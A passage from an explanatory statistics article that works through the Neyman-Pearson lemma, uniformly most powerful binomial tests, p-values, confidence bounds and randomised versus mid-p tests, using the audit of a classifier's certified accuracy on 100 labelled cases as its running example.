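Dividing by (1 − π0)(C01 − C11) doesn't change which test is cheapest. The auditor who wants the lowest expected cost should therefore maximise

Power − η × size

with the same η as before. This is the charged problem again, with η in the place of λ.

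Both auditors compare Λ with a number, and they differ in where they get it. A Bayesian calculates the number from the prior and the costs, and accepts the false-alarm rate that follows. A Neyman-Pearson auditor chooses the false-alarm rate and accepts the number that follows, which for 100 cases and α = 0.05 is 3.7, the likelihood ratio of nine errors. One prior and four costs can be replaced by a single limit because they only ever affected the verdict through a single number. (Whether the choice of α then conceals a judgement about costs is a fair objection.)

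*Neyman-Pearson and Likelihood Ratio Tests* (Hardt, 2020) shows that the penalized problem has the same solution as the original one by using each λ to set a ceiling on power. For a test within the limit, the penalty λ(size − α) is zero or negative, so subtracting it can't lower the test's score. The test's power therefore can't exceed the highest score that any test achieves at that λ. With α = 0.05, the ceiling is 0.80 at λ = 10 and 0.72 at λ = 1. The lowest ceiling is 0.63, at λ = 3.7, and the test in the lemma reaches it. No audit of 100 cases with this false-alarm limit can detect more than 63% of classifiers that have degraded to 0.90. Hardt assumes that some λ gives a false-alarm rate of exactly α, which is true for continuous data. With error counts, the borderline probability γ must be set so that the rate equals α.

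*Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), a machine-learning textbook, derives the lemma from the Bayesian test itself. Imagine an auditor who holds any prior at all, charges 1 for a miss and charges k(1 − π0) / π0 for a false alarm. For this auditor η works out to exactly k, so the likelihood-ratio test with threshold k has the lowest possible expected cost, which is

(1 − π0) × [k × size + 1 − power]

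A rival with no more false alarms and greater power would have a lower expected cost, which is impossible because the likelihood-ratio test already minimizes that cost. The factor 1 − π0 multiplies the cost of every test, so it cancels from the comparison. The imaginary auditor's prior could be 0.5 or 0.99, because the invented cost adjusts to compensate, so nobody has to believe the prior for the proof to hold.

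### Two ways to pick a point on the ROC curve

A graph with the false-alarm rate on the horizontal axis and power on the vertical axis shows how the two tests are related. Each test is a point, and the ROC (receiver operating characteristic) curve shows the greatest power available at each false-alarm rate. By the lemma, the tests on this curve are likelihood-ratio tests. *Information, Divergence and Risk for Binary Experiments* (Reid and Williamson, 2009) describes it as an upper envelope, because the curve for any other way of scoring the data lies on or below it. The rule about three errors in a row has a power of 0.085, while the curve is above 0.4 at the same false-alarm rate.

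Some of the points on the curve for the audit of 100 cases are:

| Flags at | False-alarm rate | Power | Values of η for which a Bayesian picks this point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 errors | 0.004 | 0.30 | 16.7 to 35.2 |
| 11 errors | 0.011 | 0.42 | 7.9 to 16.7 |
| 10 errors | 0.028 | 0.55 | 3.7 to 7.9 |
| 9 errors | 0.063 | 0.68 | 1.8 to 3.7 |
| 8 errors | 0.128 | 0.79 | 0.84 to 1.8 |
| 7 errors | 0.234 | 0.88 | 0.40 to 0.84 |
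| 6 errors | 0.384 | 0.94 | 0.19 to 0.40 |

Straight lines join neighbouring points because an auditor who tosses a weighted coin to choose between two tests gets a false-alarm rate and a power between theirs. Lowering the threshold for flagging from ten errors to nine adds 0.035 to the false-alarm rate and 0.130 to the power, so the line between those points has a slope of 3.7, which is the likelihood ratio Λ of nine errors. Each line's slope equals the Λ of the result that the auditor has just begun to flag. Since the auditor flags the results with the highest Λ first, the curve gets flatter from left to right. It starts at (0, 0), where the auditor passes everything, and ends at (1, 1), where the auditor flags everything. It can't fall below the diagonal in between, because flagging at random with probability α gives a power of α.

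A Bayesian auditor chooses the point on the curve that gives the test with the lowest expected cost. Provost and Fawcett show in *Robust Classification for Imprecise Environments* that all the points with the same expected cost lie on a straight line, and in the audit the slope of that line is η. Lines nearer the top left have a lower cost, so the auditor slides a line of slope η towards that corner and chooses the last point on the curve that it touches. In one of their examples, negative cases outnumber positive ones by five to one, which in an audit would mean five reliable classifiers for every degraded one. If a miss and a false alarm cost the same, the slope is 5 and the auditor flags a classifier at ten errors. If a miss costs 25 times as much as a false alarm, the slope is one fifth and the auditor flags at six.

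A Neyman-Pearson auditor chooses a point on the curve by its horizontal position, the false-alarm rate. Provost and Fawcett describe drawing a vertical line at the highest acceptable false-alarm rate and reading off the power where the line meets the curve. At α = 0.05, the line crosses the curve between the points for nine and ten errors. This method doesn't use a slope, so the auditor needs neither a prior nor a cost.

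Provost and Fawcett also prove, under much weaker assumptions than either test requires, that some point on the curve scores at least as well as any test below it. This holds for any way of scoring tests that never lowers a score for greater power or raises it for more false alarms. A vendor and a regulator who score tests in such ways can each find a test they like best among the likelihood-ratio tests, so they only have to settle how far along the curve to go.

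The two descriptions even contain the same information. Reid and Williamson give formulas, which they credit to Erik Torgersen, for converting one into the other. With equal costs of 1, let V(π0) be the lowest expected cost that any test can achieve at prior π0. A person who knows the ROC curve can find V for every prior by trying each point on the curve. In the other direction, the greatest power at a false-alarm rate of α is the smallest value, over all priors below 1, of

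1 + [π0 α − V(π0)] / (1 − π0)

For α = 0.05, the smallest value is 0.63, at a prior of 0.79. With equal costs, this prior gives η = 3.7. Because the formula takes the minimum over all priors, it doesn't require assuming a particular one.

### What the auditor gives up

A test that ignores the prior and the costs won't in general minimise expected cost. For an auditor who keeps to the limit of 0.05, flagging at ten errors happens to minimise expected cost when the prior is 0.8 and the costs are equal. If only half of all such classifiers are still reliable, the same test has an expected cost of 0.24 per audit, compared with 0.17 for flagging at eight, and the auditor couldn't learn this from the method.

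The gap can become extreme in large samples. An auditor with 1,000 labelled cases and the same limit would flag a classifier that made 63 errors, because a reliable one makes at least that many less than 5% of the time. But 63 errors are about 1,100 times more probable at an accuracy of 0.95 than at 0.90. If those are the only two possibilities, the auditor is flagging a classifier on evidence that it is reliable. The lemma allows this because flagging only much higher error counts already gives nearly all the possible power, and the best use of the remaining false-alarm allowance is to flag counts like 63 as well. A Bayesian would flag at 63 errors only with a very strong prior belief in degradation or a very high cost of a miss.

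The test also doesn't give the auditor a probability that this particular classifier is reliable. Ten errors lead to a flag whatever the prior, but they imply a 66% probability of degradation if π0 is 0.8 and a 7% probability if π0 is 0.99. An operator deciding whether to withdraw the classifier may care more about that probability than about the test's false-alarm rate, and the auditor can't calculate it without π0.

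Finally, α doesn't limit misses. The method makes them as rare as the false-alarm limit allows, but they may still be very common. With 100 cases, at least 37% of classifiers that have degraded to 0.90 will pass. With 20 cases and the same limit, an auditor who doesn't randomize would flag a classifier at four or more errors, and 87% of the degraded classifiers would pass.

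## How is the accuracy threshold found from the binomial distribution?

An auditor flags the classifier if it gets fewer than a certain number of answers correct. The Neyman-Pearson lemma puts the threshold on Λ, but in an audit the two thresholds are equivalent, so the auditor can find the number from a table of the binomial distribution without calculating Λ.

### From Λ to a count of correct answers

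Λ is a product with one factor for each case, so its logarithm is a sum:

ln Λ = E × ln[(1 − p1) / (1 − p0)] + (n − E) × ln(p1 / p0)

Collecting the terms that contain E gives

ln Λ = n ln(p1 / p0) + E × ln[(1 − p1) p0 / ((1 − p0) p1)]

This is a straight line in E. Its slope is positive whenever p1 is below p0. For 100 cases and accuracies of 0.95 and 0.90, the line is

ln Λ = −5.41 + 0.747 E

or, since K = 100 − E,

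ln Λ = 69.31 − 0.747 K

Each additional correct answer therefore lowers ln Λ by 0.747, and the condition Λ > k becomes

K < (69.31 − ln k) / 0.747

With k = 3.7, the likelihood ratio for nine errors, the right-hand side is 91. The auditor flags any classifier that gets fewer than 91 cases right, an observed accuracy of 90% or less.

Ham, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI-Powered Hypothesis Testing*, derive the same line for a company that wants to show that its AI coding assistant writes correct programs at more than some minimum rate. Their alternative hypothesis is the higher accuracy, so the slope has the opposite sign and a large number of correct programs is evidence against the null hypothesis. They fall back on this test when a cheaper procedure that combines AI-generated and human labels runs out of cases before reaching a decision.

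The threshold on Λ depends on the degraded accuracy p1, but the critical number of correct answers does not. If p1 is 0.85, the same nine errors give a Λ of 0.79 instead of 3.7. A contract that set a threshold on Λ would therefore also have to specify p1, whereas a required number of correct answers can be calculated from p0, n and α alone.

### From two accuracies to two ranges

An auditor wants to know whether the accuracy is still at least 0.95 or has dropped below it, so testing 0.95 against 0.90 is artificial. Both of the auditor's hypotheses are composite, but the test also applies to them because the binomial distribution has a monotone likelihood ratio.

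*Theory of Statistics* (Mackey, Zhang and Wang, 2015) defines monotone likelihood ratio for a family of distributions indexed by a single number, which in an audit is the error rate. The family has this property in a statistic T if different error rates give different distributions and if, for any two error rates, the probability of the data under the higher rate divided by their probability under the lower rate never falls as T rises.

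Tebbs proves in the lecture notes *STAT 713* that the binomial family has a monotone likelihood ratio. The ratio for any two error rates has the same form as Λ, so it rises with every additional error.

Not every family of distributions behaves like this, and Mackey and colleagues give the Cauchy distribution as a counterexample. It looks like a bell curve but has much heavier tails, so extreme values are fairly common wherever its centre lies. A measurement of 2 is 2.5 times as likely if the centre has moved to 1 as it is if the centre is still at 0, but a measurement of 10 is only 1.2 times as likely. Larger measurements are therefore not always stronger evidence of a shift, and no single cut-off is best against every possible shift.

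The property holds for one common variant of the audit. If the auditor draws the 100 cases without repeats from a log of 1,000 decisions, the number of errors follows a hypergeometric distribution. UW-Madison's *Neyman-Pearson lemma and monotone likelihood ratio* (2019) lists this distribution among the families with monotone likelihood ratio, so the best test still flags the classifier when the error count is high enough. If 50 of the 1,000 decisions are wrong, the probability of ten or more errors in the sample is 0.021 and the probability of nine or more is 0.053, so the critical value is still ten.

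### The Karlin-Rubin theorem

The theorem that extends the Neyman-Pearson lemma to ranges bears the names of Samuel Karlin and Herman Rubin. Applied to an audit, Tebbs's version is as follows. Let the null hypothesis be that the error rate is at most 0.05, and the alternative that it is higher. If E is a sufficient statistic and the family has monotone likelihood ratio in E, then the test that flags when E exceeds a cut-off c is uniformly most powerful at level

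α = P(E > c), calculated at an error rate of exactly 0.05

"Uniformly most powerful" means that at every accuracy below 0.95, no other test within the same false-alarm limit has greater power.

A statistic is sufficient if the rest of the data contain no further information about the unknown number. The error count is sufficient because, given that there were ten errors, every order in which they could have occurred is equally probable, whatever the accuracy. According to UW-Madison's notes, it follows that for any test there is another that uses only the count and has the same probability of flagging at every accuracy. For example, an auditor who knew only the number of errors could imitate a rule that flags after three errors in a row. The auditor would flag with a probability equal to the share of possible orders that contain such a run.

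The proof starts from the lemma's result that, if the null hypothesis fixes accuracy at 0.95, the same cut-off on the number of errors gives the most powerful test against every lower accuracy.

The test also stays within the false-alarm limit for accuracies above 0.95, the rest of the null hypothesis, because a more accurate classifier is less likely to reach the cut-off of ten errors. Suppose each of the 100 cases is given a random number between 0 and 1 and counts as an error if the number is below the classifier's error rate. Lowering the error rate can turn errors into correct answers but never the reverse, so the probability of ten or more errors can only go down. Mackey and colleagues reach the same conclusion from the lemma. For any two accuracies, the test is the most powerful of its size at telling the lower one from the higher one, so it must do better than flagging at random with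 probability equal to that size.

Among accuracies of at least 0.95, the false-alarm rate is therefore highest at 0.95, so a test that stays within the limit there also stays within it at every higher accuracy. Any other test that stays within the limit at all these accuracies must also do so at 0.95, and the lemma has already shown that no such test has greater power.

For the test that flags at 90 correct answers or fewer, the probability of a flag at different accuracies is:

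| True accuracy | Probability of a flag | Kind of result |
|---|---|---|
| 0.97 | 0.001 | False alarm |
| 0.96 | 0.007 | False alarm |
| 0.95 | 0.028 | False alarm |
| 0.94 | 0.078 | Correct detection |
| 0.93 | 0.16 | Correct detection |
| 0.90 | 0.55 | Correct detection |
| 0.85 | 0.94 | Correct detection |

A uniformly most powerful test can still have very little power. A classifier whose accuracy has fallen to 0.94 counts as degraded, but the audit will detect the drop only about one time in thirteen. The theorem guarantees only that no other test with the same false-alarm rate, applied to the same 100 cases, would detect it more often.

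The theorem also requires a one-sided alternative. An auditor might want to detect any change from 0.95, including an improvement, since a sudden rise in accuracy could mean that the correct labels had leaked into the system. The most powerful test against an accuracy of 0.90 flags the classifier when it makes many errors, while the most powerful test against 0.99 flags it when it makes very few. No single test is most powerful against both, so there is no uniformly most powerful test.

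### The algorithm

The auditor can now find the threshold from p0, n and α:

1. Take the binomial distribution of K, the number of correct answers, at an accuracy of p0.
2. Find q, the smallest k for which P(K ≤ k) is at least α.
3. Flag the classifier if K < q. If P(K ≤ q) happens to equal α exactly, flag it at K = q as well.

Because q is the smallest number at which the cumulative probability reaches α, the probability of fewer than q correct answers is below α. Flagging the classifier only when it gets fewer than q answers correct therefore keeps that probability within the limit, and flagging it at exactly q as well would normally exceed the limit.

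At an accuracy of 0.95, the probability of 88 or fewer correct answers is 0.004. For 89 or fewer it is 0.011, for 90 or fewer 0.028, and for 91 or fewer 0.063. The first of these to reach 0.05 is the last one, so q = 91 and the auditor flags at 90 correct answers or fewer. (How to use the allowance between 0.028 and 0.05 is a separate problem.)

The threshold is easy to get wrong by one. Statistical software can calculate q directly, since q is the α quantile of the distribution. R Documentation's *The Binomial Distribution* defines the quantile as the smallest value at which the cumulative probability is at least the one requested, and qbinom(0.05, 100, 0.95) returns 91. An auditor who takes 91, instead of 90, as the highest count that leads to a flag will have a false-alarm rate of 0.063. In 1,000 audits of classifiers that are exactly as accurate as certified, this would produce about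 63 false alarms, when the vendor had agreed to at most 50 and the correct rule would produce about 28.

The auditor can make the same mistake when counting errors instead of correct answers. The 0.95 quantile of the number of errors is 9, because P(E ≤ 8) is 0.937 and P(E ≤ 9) is 0.972. The auditor should therefore flag the classifier at 10 or more errors, not at 9. In both versions the quantile is the borderline result, 91 right and 9 wrong, which a non-randomised test has to pass. The auditor can check the threshold by computing the total probability of all flagged results at p0, which should be no more than α.

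Exact equality in step 3 is rare, but it occurs in an audit of a single case with a certified accuracy of 0.95, because the probability of zero correct answers is then exactly 0.05. So q = 0, and only the extra clause makes the auditor flag when that case is wrong.

The power of the test is the probability of 90 or fewer correct answers at the degraded accuracy, p1. When p1 is 0.90, the power is 0.549, so the audit misses about 45% of classifiers that have degraded that far. The power is close to one half because a classifier with this accuracy gets 90 cases right on average, which is also the threshold. This match is a coincidence, since q was found without using p1.

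The threshold depends on the sample size and α. It is four errors for 20 cases, an observed accuracy of 80%, and 63 errors for 1,000 cases, or 93.7%. The threshold moves closer to the certified accuracy as the sample grows, because observed accuracy varies less by chance in larger samples. With 100 cases, reducing α to 0.01 raises the critical value from ten errors to twelve.

The same calculation works in the upper tail. *The Depth Ceiling* (Xu, Jettkant and Ruis, 2026) uses it to decide whether a language model is doing better than guessing at a path-finding puzzle. The null hypothesis is that the model picks one of k branches at random, and α is 0.00001. With ten branches and 100 puzzles, guessing would give ten correct answers on average, and a model must get at least 26 right to be credited with any planning.

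### When the normal approximation misleads

Many textbooks replace the binomial distribution with a normal distribution of the same mean and standard deviation. For a reliable classifier and 100 cases, the mean is 5 errors and the standard deviation is 2.18. A normal variable exceeds its mean by more than 1.645 standard deviations 5% of the time, so the auditor would flag the classifier above 5 + 1.645 × 2.18 = 8.6 errors, meaning at nine or more. This threshold is one error too low and gives a false-alarm rate of 0.063, the same as misreading the quantile.

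| Certified accuracy | Cases | Exact test flags at | Normal approximation flags at | Actual false-alarm rate of the approximation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 1,000 | 63 errors | 62 errors | 0.051 |
| 0.95 | 100 | 10 errors | 9 errors | 0.063 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 4 errors | 3 errors | 0.079 |
| 0.99 | 20 | 2 errors | 1 error | 0.18 |

The normal approximation gets worse as the expected number of errors, n(1 − p0), falls, which happens as the accuracy approaches 1 or the sample shrinks. With 50 expected errors, the inaccuracy hardly matters. With 0.2, an auditor using the approximation flags a classifier for a single wrong answer and raises a false alarm in almost one audit in five. When errors are rare, their distribution has a long right tail because the count can't fall below zero. The test's threshold lies in that tail, where the symmetrical normal curve underestimates the probability.

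The normal approximation is inaccurate partly because errors come in whole numbers. A standard remedy, the continuity correction, treats "nine or more" as "more than 8.5". This gives the right critical value in the last three rows of the table, but not in the first. It doesn't correct for the skewness of the binomial distribution. The corrected approximation puts the probability of ten or more errors at 0.019, but the true value is 0.028. With 100 cases and α = 0.01, it flags the classifier at eleven errors, which gives a false-alarm rate of 0.0115, while the exact test requires twelve.

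Another version of the normal approximation calculates the standard deviation from the observed accuracy instead of from p0. In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) examine the confidence intervals this version gives for the accuracy of language models. (CLT stands for the central limit theorem, which justifies the normal approximation in large samples.) They simulated tests of models with accuracies between 0 and 1. With 100 questions, the 95% confidence intervals contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time. If a model answers every question correctly, the estimated standard deviation is zero and the interval shrinks to a single point at 100%, even if the test had only 20 questions.

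In an audit, this version tends to err in the opposite direction. More errors increase the estimated standard deviation, which partly offsets the evidence that accuracy has fallen. For a certified accuracy of 0.99 and 100 cases, the auditor would need five errors instead of four. A classifier whose accuracy had fallen to 0.97 would then have an 18% chance of detection, compared with 35% under the exact test. For a certified accuracy of 0.95, the method happens to give the correct threshold of ten errors.

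The exact calculation takes a computer no noticeable time, so an auditor has little reason to approximate. The normal approximation is still useful for rough planning.

### The same test as a p-value

Auditors often report a p-value instead of a bare verdict. For this test, it is the probability that a classifier with an accuracy of exactly p0 would get as few cases right as the audited one did, or fewer:

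p-value = P(K ≤ observed number correct), calculated at p0

The auditor flags the classifier if the p-value is at most α. The p-value is 0.028 with 90 correct answers and 0.063 with 91, so the verdicts are the same as before. They must be, because q is defined as the point where the p-value reaches α. *Get Global Guarantees* (2025) applies a left-tailed exact test of this kind to a different property of machine-learning models, their robustness to perturbed inputs.

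The p-value is not the probability that the classifier is reliable, because that probability also depends on π0. The p-value has to be one-sided, like the test. By default, many programs give a two-sided value, which also counts surprisingly good results. One common method doubles the smaller tail, which changes 0.028 to 0.056 and passes a classifier that the one-sided test would flag.

### The same test as a confidence bound

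The auditor can also ask which accuracies are compatible with the result. *Tales from the Binomial Tail*, by Groundlight, a company that sells image classifiers, works through an example with 80 correct answers out of 100. If the true accuracy were 80%, the probability of 80 or fewer correct answers would be 54%. At a true accuracy of 83% it would be 24.8%, and at 86.3% it would be 5%. The 95% upper confidence bound is therefore 86.3%, the highest true accuracy at which the probability of a result this low or lower is still at least 5%.

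Statisticians call this the Clopper-Pearson bound. It can be found by trial and error, as in Groundlight's example, or directly, as the 0.95 quantile of a beta distribution with parameters K + 1 and n − K. The bound is 0.945 for 90 correct answers and 0.952 for 91.

Flagging a classifier when the upper bound on its accuracy is below p0 is the same test. The bound is below 0.95 exactly when a result this low would have a probability of less than 5% at an accuracy of 0.95, which means that the p-value is below α. This holds because the probability of a result this low falls steadily as the accuracy rises, so the accuracies that fit the data form an unbroken range.

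The bound is more informative than the verdict. Classifiers with 90 and 80 correct answers both fail the audit, but the first could plausibly have an accuracy as high as 0.945, and the second no more than 0.863. Readers can also compare the bound with their own standard. Someone who needed an accuracy of only 0.94 would not flag the classifier with 90 correct answers.

An auditor has to use a one-sided bound. Groundlight shows its customers two-sided 95% intervals, which leave 2.5% in each tail. For 90 correct answers, the upper end of such an interval is 0.951. The interval includes the certified accuracy, so an auditor who relied on it would pass a classifier that the test flags at α = 0.05.

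Bowyer and colleagues find exact Clopper-Pearson intervals too wide and recommend Bayesian intervals or Wilson's, which come from a normal approximation that uses the standard deviation at each candidate accuracy. Thulin (2013), in *The cost of using exact confidence intervals for a binomial proportion*, describes the choice between exact and approximate intervals as a trade-off. An exact interval contains the true accuracy with at least the stated probability, whatever that accuracy is, while a good approximate interval is shorter and meets the stated probability on average but may fall short at particular accuracies.

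An audit's false-alarm limit applies at a single certified accuracy, so Wilson's method must meet the limit there. Its average performance across accuracies may matter to someone comparing many models of unknown accuracy. With 91 correct answers, Wilson's one-sided upper bound is 0.947, so an auditor using it would flag the classifier. This gives a false-alarm rate of 0.063, and a vendor who had agreed to 0.05 would have good reason to object.

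## Why can the test rarely reach its significance level exactly, and what can be done?

An auditor who sets α = 0.05 for an audit of 100 cases cannot get a false-alarm rate of exactly 0.05, because errors come in whole numbers. A critical value of ten errors gives a rate of 0.028, and lowering it to nine raises the rate to 0.063, so the auditor ends up using ten.

### The gap between attainable sizes

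The step from 0.028 to 0.063 is the probability that a reliable classifier makes exactly nine errors. With 20 cases, the attainable sizes on either side of 0.05 are 0.075 and 0.016. With 1,000 cases, they are 0.051 and just under 0.04. The steps shrink in larger samples because the probability spreads over more counts, but they never disappear.

Statisticians call a test conservative if its size is below α. A vendor has no reason to object to such a test, since it raises fewer false alarms than the contract allows, but it also catches fewer degraded classifiers, which harms the people who depend on them. Out of 1,000 classifiers that have degraded to 0.90, flagging at ten errors catches 549, while the best test in the lemma, which uses the whole false-alarm allowance, catches 630. The loss is relatively larger in an audit of 20 cases, where the power is 0.13 instead of 0.24. An auditor who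 runs many audits leaves some of the allowance unused in each one.

### Why a larger sample can have less power

If the critical value stays the same while the sample grows, both the false-alarm rate and the power rise, because each extra case is another chance of an error. When the false-alarm rate passes 0.05, the auditor has to raise the critical value by one, and both drop. A graph of power against sample size therefore has a sawtooth shape.

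| Cases | Flags at | Size | Power | Power if the test used the whole allowance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95 | 9 errors | 0.048 | 0.618 | 0.622 |
| 96 | 10 errors | 0.022 | 0.495 | 0.625 |
| 100 | 10 errors | 0.028 | 0.549 | 0.630 |
| 105 | 10 errors | 0.038 | 0.612 | 0.647 |
| 110 | 10 errors | 0.049 | 0.671 | 0.673 |
| 111 | 11 errors | 0.023 | 0.559 | 0.675 |
| 121 | 11 errors | 0.040 | 0.675 | 0.699 |

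Adding a 96th case to an audit of 95 reduces the power from 0.618 to 0.495. Every sample size from 96 to 105 gives less power than 95, so the round number 100 is a poor choice here.

*Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* gives a more extreme example, with the same two error rates and the same α. The power falls from about 0.150 with seven cases to about 0.038 with eight. In a sample of seven, two errors are enough to flag the classifier, because a reliable one makes two or more only 4.4% of the time. In a sample of eight, that probability is 5.7%, which exceeds α, so the auditor must require three errors, and the size falls to 0.006.

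The last column of the table shows that the extra evidence doesn't itself make the audit worse. An auditor with 96 cases could always ignore one, so the best test on 96 cases has at least as much power as the best test on 95. Power can still fall with a test that only flags above a fixed count, because that test may leave more than half of its allowance unused, while the best test uses all of it.

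The remedy in *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* is a "stable budget", the smallest sample size at which the power reaches its target and stays at or above it for every larger sample. Suppose the auditor wants a power of 0.60 against an accuracy of 0.90. The power first reaches 0.60 at 94 cases but falls below it again at 96 and at 111. It stays at or above 0.60 from 115 cases onwards, so the stable budget is 115. The paper's method, IRIS, needs this guarantee because it compares a gateway with several possible substitute models and sends as many queries as the hardest comparison requires. The easier comparisons then get more queries than they need, which could lower their power without a stable budget.

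A stable budget also suits an auditor who can't predict how many labels will arrive. An auditor who controls the sample size can do better by choosing the largest one before the critical value rises. With a certified accuracy of 0.95 and α = 0.05, for example, samples of 95, 110 and 125 each give a size of at least 0.048. The vendor can check the size in advance because it depends only on p0, n and α.

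An auditor who has already paid for 100 labels could decide to count only the first 95 cases drawn, which raises the power from 0.549 to 0.618. The auditor has to decide this before anyone sees the labels. Otherwise, the auditor could always discard five cases that the classifier got right, and would then flag every classifier with nine errors.

### One formula for three tests

With the sample fixed at 100, the only result in dispute is nine errors. Ten errors lead to a flag and eight to a pass under each of the three tests that statisticians usually consider. Habiger and Rudra (2026), in *Minimally Discrete and Minimally Randomized p-Values*, describe the three with a single formula. For an audit that finds e errors, it is

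p(u) = P0(E > e) + u × P0(E = e)

where P0 again assumes a reliable classifier and u is a number between 0 and 1. The formula counts every worse result in full, but only a share u of the result that occurred. The auditor flags the classifier if p(u) is at most α. For nine errors,

p(u) = 0.0282 + 0.0349 u

which is below 0.05 if u is less than about 0.62.

| Test | Value of u | Verdict at nine errors | Size | Power |
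|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative | 1 | Pass | 0.028 | 0.55 |
| Randomised | Drawn at random | Flag with probability 0.62 | 0.050 | 0.63 |
| Mid-p | ½ | Flag | 0.063 | 0.68 |

Setting u = 1 gives the ordinary p-value.

### The randomised test

In a randomised test, the auditor flags every classifier that makes ten or more errors, and draws u uniformly between 0 and 1 to decide whether to flag one that makes exactly nine. Out of 1,000 reliable classifiers, about 28 make ten or more errors and 35 make exactly nine. The auditor flags 22 of those 35, which brings the false alarms to 50, the most the limit allows. Out of 1,000 degraded classifiers, 549 make ten or more errors and 130 make exactly nine, and the auditor flags about 81 of the 130.

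The randomised test is the one in the Neyman-Pearson lemma, so no other test within the significance level has more power. Egon Pearson expected statisticians to accept randomised tests, but few use them. Habiger and Rudra note that people sometimes see the randomised test as a way to illustrate the lemma rather than as a practical method. In *Testing with p\*-values*, Wang (2020) calls randomisation "generally undesirable in testing".

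Suppose two vendors submit classifiers, and each gets 91 of 100 cases right. If the auditor decides each verdict by a separate random draw, there is a 47% chance that one passes and the other fails. The vendor who fails can't learn anything from the verdict or fix anything in response. A Bayesian auditor never needs such a draw, because the expected loss of a mixture of two tests lies between the expected losses of the two, so at least one of them does no worse than the mixture.

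A private draw is also easy to abuse. An auditor who wants to flag the classifier can secretly redraw up to twice after an unwelcome result, and will then succeed about 95% of the time.

A public draw solves the second problem. Before the audit begins, the auditor and the vendor could agree that if the classifier makes nine errors, they will flag it if the last two digits of a particular lottery result on a particular date are below 62. Neither side can influence the number, and the verdict is reproducible in the sense that everyone who looks up the number reaches the same one. Rounding the probability down to 0.62 keeps the size just inside the limit, at 0.0498.

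Drawing the number in public doesn't make it relevant to the classifier. The draw improves the audit's average performance, but it doesn't make an individual verdict better founded. Sampling also brings luck into the audit, because a different random sample of 100 cases might easily have contained eight errors or ten. If two auditors test the same degraded classifier on separate samples, they disagree 50% of the time using the conservative test and 47% of the time using the randomised one. But luck in the draw is harder to accept than luck in sampling, because a worse classifier is more likely to get a sample with many errors, whereas the draw doesn't depend on the classifier's quality.

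### Leaving the borderline result open

The auditor can also do the calculation for a randomised test without making the random draw. *AICO* (Giesecke, Horel and Jirachotkulthorn, 2026) does this to test whether a particular input, such as a borrower's payment history, helps a model to predict. It replaces the input with a typical value and counts the test cases in which the model's error grows. If the input is useless, the error grows in at most about half of the cases, so the test can compare the count with a binomial distribution and has the same gap between attainable sizes.

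Their p-value is a random number from an interval. The upper end is the ordinary p-value, and the lower end is the probability of a strictly more extreme count. In the audit of 100 cases, the intervals are:

| Errors | Interval of p-values | Verdict at α = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.063 to 0.128 | Pass |
| 9 | 0.028 to 0.063 | Open |
| 10 | 0.011 to 0.028 | Flag |

If the whole interval lies on one side of α, the verdict is clear. If α falls inside it, Giesecke and colleagues call the evidence equivocal. A random draw from the interval would settle the matter, but they write that "there is often no need to force a decision" and consider it enough to report the two ends.

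That is easier in their setting than in an audit. Their main simulated experiments use 500,000 test cases, so no interval is wider than about 0.001 and α rarely falls inside one. With 100 cases, the result stays open in 3.5% of audits of reliable classifiers and 13% of audits of degraded ones. A hospital with an open result still has to decide whether to keep using the classifier. Treating open results as passes is equivalent to using the conservative test, while treating them as flags gives a false-alarm rate of 0.063.

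Reporting the interval instead of a bare "pass" lets readers see that a slightly different rule would have flagged the classifier. An open result could also justify buying more labels, provided that the auditor has fixed the rule for the second batch in advance and counted its false alarms towards the limit.

### The mid-p test

The mid-p-value avoids the random draw by setting u to its average value, one half. For nine errors, the mid-p-value is 0.046, so the auditor flags the classifier.

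Wang explains that the mid-p-value is attractive because, when the null hypothesis is true, its average is exactly one half, the same as for a number drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. The ordinary p-value of a count has a higher average, which also shows that it is conservative. But Wang also explains that the mid-p-value isn't valid, because a valid p-value must fall at or below α with probability at most α, for every α. At α = 0.05, the mid-p-value falls below α 6.3% of the time.

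The excess can't be arbitrarily large. Wang points out that doubling a mid-p-value makes it valid, which means that a mid-p test never has a size above 2α. For a single count, this follows from the formula:

2 × p(½) = P0(E > e) + P0(E ≥ e)

The second term on the right is the ordinary p-value, which is therefore never more than twice the mid-p-value. A very small audit can reach this bound. If the certified accuracy is 0.90 and the auditor checks only one case, an error has an ordinary p-value of 0.10 and a mid-p-value of 0.05. The mid-p test would flag the classifier for that one error, and its false-alarm rate would be 0.10.

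For samples near 100, the mid-p test stays closer to the limit, but its size still varies with the number of cases. Between 95 and 110 cases, it ranges from 0.032 at 102 cases to 0.066 at 101. Doubling the mid-p-value would restore the guarantee, but the result can never be smaller than the ordinary p-value, so doubling has no advantage in a single audit. For ten errors, the doubled value is 0.040 and the ordinary p-value is 0.028.

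Lee (2026), in *Assessing survival models by interval testing with Poisson-binomial distributions*, gives a case in which the mid-p-value is a sensible choice. A survival model predicts how many patients in a drug trial will die in each period, and Lee compares these predictions with the actual deaths. In one example, the model predicted 4.8 deaths among 187 patients in the first period, but only one patient died, which gives a mid-p-value of 0.027. Lee accepts that randomised p-values would have the right distribution, but prefers mid-p-values for reproducibility and clarity. Lee uses the flags for single periods as an informal guide to where a model fits badly and doesn't reject a model over a single flag, so a false-alarm rate slightly above its nominal value does little harm.

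When a vendor has agreed to a limit of 0.05 in a contract, the test should meet that limit at the sample size the auditor uses, not just on average over a range of sample sizes. If the vendor and the regulator both prefer to flag at nine errors, they can write α = 0.063 into the contract and use the ordinary test, which then has exactly the agreed size and a power of 0.68. They could also agree on 0.028. Choosing α from the attainable sizes does no harm as long as both sides do it before the audit, because once they know that there were nine errors, choosing between 0.028 and 0.063 decides the verdict.

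### Breaking ties by which cases were wrong

The conservative test's false-alarm probability changes in large steps because the test must flag either all 1.9 trillion arrangements of nine errors or none. Habiger and Rudra propose ranking the arrangements in advance and flagging them one at a time until flagging another would exceed the significance level.

Their example has five trials, each of which succeeds or fails. Under the null hypothesis the probability of success is 0.5, under the alternative it is 0.8, and α is 0.1. Five successes have a probability of 1/32, or 0.031, under the null hypothesis. Four or more have a probability of 6/32, or 0.1875, so a test that uses only the number of successes must either reject at five and leave most of the allowance unused, or exceed the limit. The randomised test rejects after five successes and also rejects with some probability γ after four.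 The allowance left after five successes is 0.1 − 0.03125 = 0.06875, and the probability of exactly four is 0.15625, so

γ = 0.06875 / 0.15625 = 0.44

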